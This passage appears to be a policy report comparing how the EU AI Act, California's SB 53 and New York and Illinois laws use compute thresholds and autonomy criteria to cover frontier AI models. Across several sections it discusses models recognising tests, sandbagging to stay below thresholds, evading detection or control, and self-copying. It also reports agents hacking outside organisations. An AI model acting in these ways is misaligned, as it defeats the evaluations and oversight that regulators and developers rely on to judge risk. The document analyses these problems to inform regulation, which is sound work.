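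Outside evaluators reduce some of the developer's control over a test if they have enough access. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that visible misbehaviour could fall because models had learned to evade detection, and that checking this requires deep access to a company's internal systems. Access to a model's internal activity may also help. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users.

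Even a well-placed evaluator may be unable to reach a conclusion. One declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test. A statute should specify what happens in such cases, and the safest rule is that the duty applies until someone obtains a valid result. Evaluators also face legal risks, because testing a model for weapons skills can breach American export-control law, according to Lawfare. And the public may not learn what official testers find. Days after President Trump's June order on AI testing, officials reportedly told the government's testing centre to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

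A safety margin allows for honest mistakes in elicitation as well as sampling error. Suppose legislators consider a 40-hour horizon dangerous and expect that better tools could lengthen a model's measured horizon sixfold, as the larger token budget did in the UK experiment. They would then set the trigger at 40/6, or about 6.7 hours. With horizons doubling every four months, the duty would begin about ten months earlier than without the margin, and it would cover many systems that never become dangerous. No margin protects against deliberate sandbagging, because a model that can control its score can stay below any threshold.

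Repeat testing after release would catch improvements that users discover, and it is the closest equivalent of testing a car on the road. OpenAI has proposed replaying real conversations with a new model's answers replacing the old ones, so that the model is less likely to identify the conversation as a test. This only partly hides the test. Li and colleagues replaced the last nine messages and found that traces of the original model's style still affected whether other models classified the conversations as tests. Testing after release also comes too late for models with published weights, because nobody can recall them.

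A law that penalizes developers for weak elicitation needs to define how much effort is enough. A regulator could compare the developer's score with the best result that outsiders get from the same model within, say, six months, using tools that existed at the time of the original test. If outsiders scored much higher, the developer would have to explain its methods. This would be fairer than punishing every low score, but developers could respond by restricting outsiders' access, so the law would have to protect that access.

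Whistleblower protections help employees disclose what test results can't show, such as an instruction to stop improving a scaffold once the score neared the threshold. The Volkswagen employee confirmed in one meeting what regulators had been trying to establish for more than a year. But employees can report only what they know, and if a model underperforms on its own, there may be nobody to come forward.

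### Falsifying a compute count

Training compute is much harder to fake than a test score, which a single line in a model's instructions can lower. A run of 10^26 operations on Nvidia H100 chips at half their peak speed takes about 56 million chip-hours, or 25,000 chips for three months. To report half the true figure, a developer would have to hide 28 million chip-hours from its cloud provider or its own accountants. A model also cannot reduce the compute that was used to train it. A company can exploit disputes over what counts as training, but most of those concern definitions that a regulator can tighten.

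A regulator could use training compute to check test results. If a model took 10^26 operations to train and scores well below others that took a tenth as much, the regulator would have good reason to fine-tune it and test it again, though the developer may simply have trained it badly. A strong model distilled from a larger one would escape this check, because its low training compute would make a low score look normal.

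## Autonomy as a criterion in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, but the developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also impose the same duties for a model below the threshold, after weighing a list of criteria that includes the model's "level of autonomy". The Act therefore already contains a rudimentary autonomy trigger, although it does not define "level of autonomy".

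### High-impact capabilities and the presumption

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This test is relative, so the required level rises as the best models improve. A model whose ability to break into networks stayed the same could meet the definition in 2026 but not in 2028, even though it would be no less dangerous to a network with the same defences. The definition also does not specify how many models count as the most advanced, or whether a model must match them in all capabilities or only some. For example, an agent could equal the best models at unattended programming but be far behind them in medicine and law.

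According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text in force on 27 July 2026, a model has "systemic risk" if an evaluation with appropriate tools and benchmarks finds high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, but a model found to have them qualifies at any level of compute.

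Article 52 of the EU AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the capability condition, or once the developer knows that it will. A developer that used far less than 10^25 operations must therefore notify if its model matches the most capable models. But there is no official benchmark for deciding whether it does, whereas a compute budget gives a clear date for the deadline to start. A study on compute in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes notification when a developer commits the resources for pre-training, before there is any model to test.

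A developer whose model is above the threshold may argue in its notification that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays covered. The developer must rebut a presumption about capabilities with arguments about risks, which seems to make its task harder. The difference is probably small, because Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so good evidence that a model's capabilities are mediocre should count. A model's failure on an autonomy test would be weaker evidence, because a developer seeking an exemption has an incentive to elicit the model's capabilities poorly.

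### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the panel's members to vote for an alert, which is 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled.

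Article 90 of the EU AI Act lets the panel issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and the reasons for the suspicion. The Commission may then investigate, including by requesting documents and access to the model. An alert is therefore useful even when the panel lacks proof, because it can lead to a test that would provide that proof.

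To designate a model, the Commission must take account of the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy use
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, "its level of autonomy and scalability", and the tools it can use
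- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users

The annex gives its criteria no weights and sets no minimum score. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the decision should rest on an "overall assessment". The recital refers to capabilities equivalent to those captured by the set threshold, which would be a low bar now that many unremarkable models have passed 10^25 FLOP. Article 51 instead refers to equivalence with high-impact capabilities, and an article prevails over a recital where they conflict.

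### What "level of autonomy" leaves open

The autonomy criterion in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) could refer to a model's capability to act autonomously or to the autonomy it is granted. The criterion's place among benchmarks and evaluations suggests capability. But recital 12, which explains the autonomy of AI systems, covers both independence from human involvement and the capability to operate without human intervention, so the text supports either reading.

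The term "level" implies a scale, but the Act does not define one. It does not mention task length, success rates, token budgets or scaffold quality, each of which can change a result several-fold. "Scalability" is even vaguer and could mean how many copies can run at once, how much performance improves with more computation, or how easily the model spreads through the market.

Access to tools is a problem for a different reason, because tools are usually part of the system and the annex is about models. A developer could release a model with no tools and leave its customers to add them. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Adding a scaffold uses no training compute, so a small firm whose software turns an ordinary model into a capable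 agent would not become responsible for the model under that rule, and any designation would fall on the original developer.

In its answers to common questions, the European Commission says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" when it designates a model. It adds that its thinking about agents is preliminary and that the Act has no separate legal category for them. If autonomy can be decisive, one strong result could outweigh a small parameter count and few users. The Commission has not explained what such a result would look like.

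Recital 110 addresses the concerns behind an autonomy trigger more directly. It names the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models", and lists autonomy and access to tools among the factors that influence systemic risk. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty by itself, and Annex XIII does not mention replication. The Commission could cite the recital to justify treating a replication test as relevant evidence. It would still have to decide which of the widely differing published tests to rely on, and whether a model copying itself onto a computer the tester supplied is enough.

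### A proposed measure of capability

In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, published six outside studies to help put these rules into practice. One of them, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), describes how a number could replace the vague comparison with "the most advanced" models. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

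The regulator would test models on a basket of public benchmarks and combine each model's results into one score. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of results along which the models differ most. In a trial with 33 models and four benchmarks, this combination accounted for 69% of the variation, and the formula was

Score = 2.60 × K + 3.27 × S + 2.30 × M + 1.98 × H − 5.25

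Here K is the model's result on MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), S on GPQA-diamond (difficult science), M on MATH-level-5 (mathematics) and H on HumanEval (short programming problems), each as a fraction between 0 and 1. OpenAI's GPT-4o had 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902, which gives a score of about 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. The regulator would pick a reference model and cover every model that scores at least as high. Nine of the 33 models qualify if the reference is GPT-4o, but only two if it is o1-preview. The choice of reference is a policy decision, which Hobbhahn and colleagues leave to the regulator.

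Their results can be compared with training compute for three models whose developers published parameter and token counts. The compute figures here use the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (active parameters for DeepSeek-V3) and D is the number of training tokens.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Above 10^25? | At or above GPT-4o? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.83 | No | Yes |
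| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.11 | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.52 | Yes | No |

Compute and measured capability lead to opposite results for all three. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B and scored far higher. However, the table is selective, and the trial was a proof of concept. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models of early 2025, came 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it answered, so a regulator that tested it the same way would have wrongly exempted it.

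The proposal is less useful for measuring autonomy. The trial included no agent tests. The full basket adds two, which are small subsets of SWE-Bench Verified (real software bugs) and MLE-Bench (machine-learning engineering), but the regulator would run them last to save money. In the illustrative version, the regulator immediately stops testing any model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, so a skilled agent with patchy general knowledge would never reach the agent tests.

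Cost is also an argument against longer tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a benchmark may be too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. METR's time-horizon test takes at least one to two weeks. Hobbhahn and colleagues would also accept a simple scaffold with a command line, Python and an editing tool, because they want to rank models rather than measure each one's best performance. This is reasonable for ranking, but it would understate what a determined user could get an agent to do.

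They recommend revising the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, and dropping any benchmark on which the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum. They suspected that HumanEval had already reached that point by May 2025. If the developer reports a low score and the regulator gets a substantially higher one using the same stated method, the regulator's score prevails. This rule addresses careless or dishonest testing, but not a model that underperforms no matter who tests it.

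### Duties and the Code of Practice

Designation brings the same Article 55 duties as crossing the compute threshold, including adversarial testing and incident reporting. Developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Those that don't follow it must show that they comply by other adequate means, as Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* explains.

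The Code is much more specific about autonomy than Annex XIII. Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must examine, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and connects it with self-replication, self-improvement, deception and the pursuit of power. Its list of capabilities to consider includes operating autonomously, planning over long periods and automating AI research. The Code lists tools and the degree of human oversight separately, which distinguishes a model's capabilities from the freedom people give it to act.

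Signatories must also test with strong elicitation, including scaffolds and tools that match the expected use, and guard against models that hide their abilities. If a model copies its own weights out of a company's systems, the company must send the authorities a first report within five days of learning of it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that each company must also assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking its systemic risks.

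For each risk, the developer defines tiers by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that its model has not reached, and plans safeguards for them. These tiers are capability triggers, but each developer sets its own, so two developers could respond differently to the same replication score. The Code does not affect developers whose models are outside the systemic-risk category unless they follow it voluntarily. Its provisions on autonomy therefore govern what happens after a model is classified and do not determine which models the law covers.

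### A model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations

Suppose a developer releases a model in the EU that took 6 × 10^24 operations to train. It completes long software tasks as reliably as the best model on sale but scores only 60% on MMLU-Pro. Under the Commission's guidelines, it would count as a general-purpose model because it generates text and exceeds the threshold of 10^23 operations, so its developer has to provide technical documentation and a copyright policy. The heavier duties apply only if the model has systemic risk.

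Even if the developer's estimate is 30% too low, the true figure is about 8.6 × 10^24 operations, still under the threshold, so for now the developer must notify only if the model has high-impact capabilities. Another 4 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning would bring the estimated total to the threshold, and any more would trigger the presumption. The developer's lawyers will argue that a model with mediocre general knowledge does not match the most advanced ones. The Joint Research Centre proposal would support them, since the model would fail its first step. They would probably advise against notifying.

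The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would then have to find the agent results itself. It might read the developer's marketing, hear from a customer or a whistleblower, or receive an alert from the scientific panel. It could ask for logs and test reports, and then for access to the model. The useful evidence would be complete agent runs with a stated token budget and scaffold, compared with runs of the leading models under the same conditions.

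To designate the model, the Commission would have to explain why one criterion outweighs the rest. The model's parameter count, training data and compute are all modest, and it has few registered users because it is new. The Commission would have to rely on the model's autonomy and access to tools, and argue that equal performance on long tasks amounts to equivalent capability overall. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives the developer a right to be heard first. The developer would probably challenge the choice of tasks, and a wide confidence interval would help its case, because the Commission bears the burden of proof for models below the compute threshold.

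If the Commission designates the model on 1 June 2027, the developer can request a reassessment from 1 December if it gives objective, detailed and new reasons. Progress in other models may be one such reason. If the length of the longest tasks that leading agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will be 2.8 times as great by December, and the model will no longer match the most advanced ones. The Commission could then release the developer from the duties that came with designation, even though the model can still do everything it could in June. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait at least another six months before asking again.

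The developer could also challenge the designation before the EU's General Court, normally within two months. The duties would continue in the meantime unless the court suspended them. EU judges usually give the Commission wide latitude on complex technical assessments and look for procedural faults, poor reasoning or obvious error. They would therefore be unlikely to decide for themselves how autonomous the model is. They have fuller powers over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase.

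### The position in December 2026

The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the amendments that Parliament and the Council of the EU (2026) adopted in June. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months. By early December it did not appear to have adopted one. It also did not appear to have announced any designation under Annex XIII, any successful rebuttal, or the public list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires.

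Enforcement has begun, however. The duties have applied since August 2025, though models already on the market by then have two extra years to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and include fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover and orders to withdraw a model. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical talks with companies as the Commission's first choice, with formal powers in reserve. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after the powers took effect. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions, so the office must have some working list of those models.

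The first serious cases concern what agents did. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, that the Commission could even recall models. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. An autonomy criterion would not help if the most autonomous models are still in the laboratory and the Act does not cover them there.

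The AI Office may also lack the means to look for capable models below the threshold. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). If officials hear about a major incident at OpenAI that way, they could easily miss a capable agent from a small developer.

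### A number or open criteria

With a fixed compute threshold, developers can tell before training whether the law will apply and what to budget for compliance. A fixed threshold also treats competitors equally and leaves officials little room for favouritism. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, accepts compute for now because benchmarks saturate, change often and lack standard methods, but it asks for a capability-based alternative.

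The argument for open criteria is that a numerical threshold becomes outdated and rewards developers who find a way to stay below it, whereas developers can't plan around criteria with no stated cut-off. *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that compute thresholds may favour particular technologies and business models and still miss the real level of risk. DeepSeek-V3 is a good example of what a compute threshold misses.

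This openness makes the autonomy criterion hard to use. A developer can't tell in advance whether it is covered, and the Commission can't easily defend a designation based on a test it chose after seeing the model. Officials will probably rely on the presumption and save designation for obvious cases. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (February 2025) argues that efficiency gains and distillation undermine the threshold and that the Commission lacks the resources to make up for it.

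The Commission could make the criterion more predictable without a new law. Article 52 allows it to specify and update the Annex XIII criteria by delegated act, and Article 51 requires it to supplement benchmarks and indicators when necessary. The Commission could name an agent test, fix the token budget and scaffold, state who runs the test, and publish the score above which it will open a designation inquiry. The developer could still contest the designation itself. A delegated act could not drop the comparison with the most advanced models, because delegated acts may not change a law's essential elements. Parliament and the Council would probably have to amend the Act to set a fixed level of dangerous autonomy that continued to apply as the most advanced models improved.

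## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models. In all three, coverage depends on training compute and the developer's revenue rather than on autonomy. Each law includes autonomy among the dangers that a covered developer must assess and the incidents it must report. Under the EU's Annex XIII, by contrast, a model's autonomy can help bring it under the law.

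California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. New York and Illinois copied most of its wording. Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation* notes that major AI developers are based in California and that the state produces 14.5% of American GDP, so its rules might largely serve as a national standard.

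### Who has to comply

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large" frontier developer is one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

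Most of the duties fall on large developers. Smaller developers must still publish basic facts about each frontier model, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller ones seem to risk little by ignoring the reporting rules.

In its definitions, SB 53 describes an AI model as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", but it sets no minimum level, so the phrase doesn't exclude any system.

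A capable model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is exempt from the main duties, even if its developer is large. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave the example of DeepSeek's models, which fell below the threshold although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. California's legislators wrote in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

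The law's whistleblower rules cover more models than its other provisions because they use the term "foundation model" instead of "frontier model". Once a company has trained one frontier model, its safety staff can warn the state's Attorney General about a catastrophic risk from any of its general-purpose models, including those trained with less than 10^26 operations.

### What the laws say about autonomy

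Most of SB 53's duties depend on its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things. One is to give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The other two concern autonomy:

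- "engaging in conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", where the conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

SB 53 compares a model's conduct with a human's crime, so a court does not have to decide whether a model can intend anything. The word "meaningful" is probably meant for cases where an operator clicks "approve" without reading, since a court could find that such a person supervised nothing. The oversight language describes the autonomy a model has been granted, or the lack of any check on a particular action. But to know whether the risk is foreseeable, a developer has to find out what its model can do alone. Tests of time horizon and self-replication are obvious evidence of this, though SB 53 does not name any test.

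The rules on incidents are much narrower. A developer must report "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" within 15 days of discovering it. If an agent copied itself to a rented server and ran there for a month without hurting anyone, neither this clause nor the one on stolen or leaked weights would apply, because both require death or injury. The developer would have to report only if the agent had deceived the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". Under the EU's Code of Practice, a model that copies its own weights out of the company's systems is reportable whether or not anyone is hurt.

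SB 53 has stronger rules on companies' internal use of their models. A large developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". It must also review its risk assessments before using a model extensively in-house, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of internal use, normally every three months. These duties apply even before a model is released, which matters because a company's own staff are often the first to let a new model work unattended. It is still unclear how far the EU's AI Act covers a model that has not reached the market.

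### SB 1047 and its performance clause

California had already tried to pass a stricter law. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology to review developers' yearly certifications. As introduced in February 2024, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks as one trained with that much compute in 2024.

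California's first version set a compute threshold, but it also used capability to cover some models below the threshold and to exempt developers of some models above it from most of the duties. To qualify for the exemption, a developer had to determine that its model did not have a "hazardous capability" and would not come close to having one, even allowing for later improvements. One such capability was causing at least $500 million in damage by autonomously doing something that would be a crime if a human did it.

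The performance clause tied the law to the abilities of 2024, and start-ups and open-source developers objected that they would soon reach that level cheaply. The arithmetic supports them. If 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024 and the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, the cost three years later is

$70 million / 6^3 ≈ $324,000

Even ten times that figure is within reach of a small company. Such a company also could not have known before training whether its model would score high enough to fall under the law. By June 2024 Wiener had removed the clause and limited the bill to models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, a condition described in an analysis for the California State Assembly.

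The new condition reassured small developers, but critics argued that a threshold with no way to add other measures would become obsolete. They said it could cover routine development and miss smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 on similar grounds, writing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

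Newsom then turned to a group of experts. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would manage the risks and disclose how they did it, and others would check. SB 53 followed this advice on duties but did not address Newsom's complaint about size. It kept the 10^26 threshold, replaced the cost of the model with the revenue of the company, and did not restore the performance clause or the capability exemption. However, SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, a lighter burden for which a crude trigger is easier to defend.

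The autonomy wording also changed, from conduct with "limited" human oversight in the final text of SB 1047 to conduct with "no meaningful" human oversight in SB 53. An agent whose owner checked its work once a day might have met SB 1047's wording but not SB 53's.

### How a company's own threshold becomes binding

SB 53 requires large developers to set their own capability thresholds and keep to them, but sets none itself. Each developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework on ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk and the safeguards it applies as a result. A developer that does not follow its framework breaks the law, and the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own policy mainly risked damage to its reputation.

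Suppose a company promises in its framework that if a model completes a replication test in at least half of its runs, nobody at the company will use it until its weights are under stronger security. The model succeeds in six runs out of ten, and staff start using it without the extra security. The company has broken the law, although no statute mentions a replication test. The state has to prove only that the company made the promise, got the score and did not act on it, not that the model is dangerous.

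The company in this example chose the test, the pass mark, the number of runs and the safeguard. A competitor could set its mark at nine runs out of ten and lawfully use an equally capable model without the extra security. The definition of catastrophic risk limits these choices somewhat, since a framework that omitted unsupervised crime or loss of control would be visibly incomplete. But the framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that this leaves the public without minimum safeguards and that agencies should be able to set standards and enforce them.

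A company can also change its promises without anyone's approval, but if the change is material, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The law allows changes such as Anthropic's decision to drop autonomous replication from its thresholds for stronger safeguards. The 30 days seem to run from the change, so a company could raise a threshold shortly before a release and explain why afterwards.

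Companies also tend to word their promises more vaguely when the promises are binding. A lawyer who expects the Attorney General to read the framework will prefer "appropriate security" to a named standard. The maximum penalty of $1 million is small for companies of this size, at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. The EU's limit of 3% of yearly revenue would be $15 million for a company with revenue of $500 million.

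SB 53 gives some protection against manipulated tests. A company that held its model back in a test and published the score as the model's true ability could violate the law's ban on materially misleading statements. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and it is hard to prove that a company deliberately failed to draw out its model's full ability.

### New York and Illinois

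New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as passed in 2025, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, so a bad test result could in effect have blocked a release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. In March 2026 the state replaced the text with the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which follows California's law closely and omits the ban. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*,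 call the remaining differences minor but meaningful.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which uses the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | General-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
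| Covered developers | Anyone who trains one; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California |
| Autonomy language | Serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful oversight; evading control; loss of control; circumventing oversight in internal use | Same | Same |
| Main duties | Safety framework, report on each new model, summaries of internal-use risk, incident reports within 15 days | Same, but framework "in detail" and incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement every two years | Same as California, but incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement; yearly independent audit |
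| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties, including audits, from 1 January 2028 |

Large developers need a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, which makes the statement a little like a licence. At present it has to contain names, addresses, major owners and contacts, none of which concerns a model's abilities. But it must also contain whatever else the new office in the Department of Financial Services requires, and the department has broad power to make rules. The office could perhaps ask for the results of autonomy tests. A bill in the New York Senate, *S 10456* (2026), would go further by having the office set minimum standards for the frameworks.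 It was sent to committee in May 2026.

Illinois addresses a different weakness, that a company's published account may be untrue. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois as the first state to require independent safety audits. Under the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and must see unredacted documents. The developer pays for the audit but cannot make the fee depend on the findings. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework.

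Such an audit would catch the company that ignored its six successes out of ten, but it would not correct a badly chosen test. If a company ran a weak test exactly as promised, the auditor would have to report compliance. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 also required yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow, but the final law left them out.

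The shortage of auditors may be an obstacle. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that California legislators passed a separate bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028. The same article says that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of tokens, and that OpenAI, the company under investigation, paid for the credits. If outside checks cost that much, auditors will struggle to manage without the developer's help. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, adds that state laws require companies to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. Logs may be the only record of what an unattended agent did.

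### California's yearly review of its definitions

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" need updating. The department must try to keep the definition of "frontier model" focused on models at the frontier. Most of the 2026 Claude models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the department has good reason to recommend a change.

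The department could recommend a capability trigger, but the law requires it to consider criteria that favour compute. The definition should be simple to apply, developers should if possible be able to tell before training whether the law will cover them, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. An autonomy test does badly on all these criteria, while a lower compute threshold or a trigger based on a company's research spending does much better. The department must also align with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes, so a federal choice of trigger could carry over to California.

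An autonomy test might still supplement the compute threshold. Developers above the threshold would know from their compute that they were covered, and a model below it would be covered only after a strong result on the test. This would bring back something like the performance clause of SB 1047, along with the complaint that small developers could not predict whether it would cover them. A fixed revenue condition would partly address that complaint. Maldonado, who wants a definition based on capabilities, would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and update it instead of a state agency.

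The department's recommendations take effect only if the legislature passes another law, which Americans for Responsible Innovation considers one of SB 53's main faults. The review also doesn't cover the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, so the department has no instruction to consider whether loss of control should be reportable before someone is injured. By contrast, the yearly report from New York's office can recommend updates to any part of that state's law, starting in January 2028.

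### Carnegie and the American Enterprise Institute

Two think tanks assessed the state laws in autumn 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*, written by John Bailey and published on 22 October, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, published on 10 November, also defends disclosure as a first step. It argues that a law that produces evidence is useful while governments still know too little, because acting too soon may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave people exposed. One of its writers now works at Anthropic and another at the California office that receives the incident reports.

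Bailey and Carnegie differ mainly in emphasis. Bailey stresses the weakness of detailed rules. That argument would count against writing an autonomy test into a statute, because METR's task set went from adequate to saturated in about a year. Carnegie puts more weight on checking what companies say. It wants California to build its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and it says more should follow SB 53.

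Carnegie's concern is more pressing for autonomy. Bailey's objection applies to a fixed test, and a state can avoid it by letting an agency revise the test. But as long as companies choose their own thresholds and run their own tests, California officials have no independent way to learn that a model has crossed a threshold.

Carnegie also asks California to prepare for recursive self-improvement, which SB 53 covers only indirectly, through its rules on internal use. If a company's AI agents took over most of its research without evading control or hurting anyone, the company would have no incident to report. Its framework would have to address the change only if the company judged that it could lead to a catastrophe.

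## US federal proposals that combine compute thresholds with capability tests

The state laws mostly leave testing to the developer, but several federal proposals would have someone else examine the model. These proposals share a rough two-stage design. First, a simple screen based on training compute, company size or both selects the models worth examining. Then the results of a test determine what the developer of a selected model must do. Under this design, a regulator does not have to test every new model, and a ban on release can be based on evidence of danger instead of the size of a training run.

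### What a screen misses

Suppose that the screen selects 80% of dangerous models, and that the test identifies 75% of the dangerous models it is applied to. These figures are invented. The share caught overall is

0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60

Of 100 dangerous models, the compute threshold excludes 20 from testing and another 20 pass the test, so 60 are caught. A perfect test would catch only 80, because the 20 below the threshold would still go untested.

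A regulator is also less likely to notice a dangerous model that fell below the compute threshold than one that wrongly passed the capability test. It has a file on every model that passed and can retest those models with better tools. Models below the threshold have no test results, so the regulator can't tell how many of them are dangerous unless it tests a sample.

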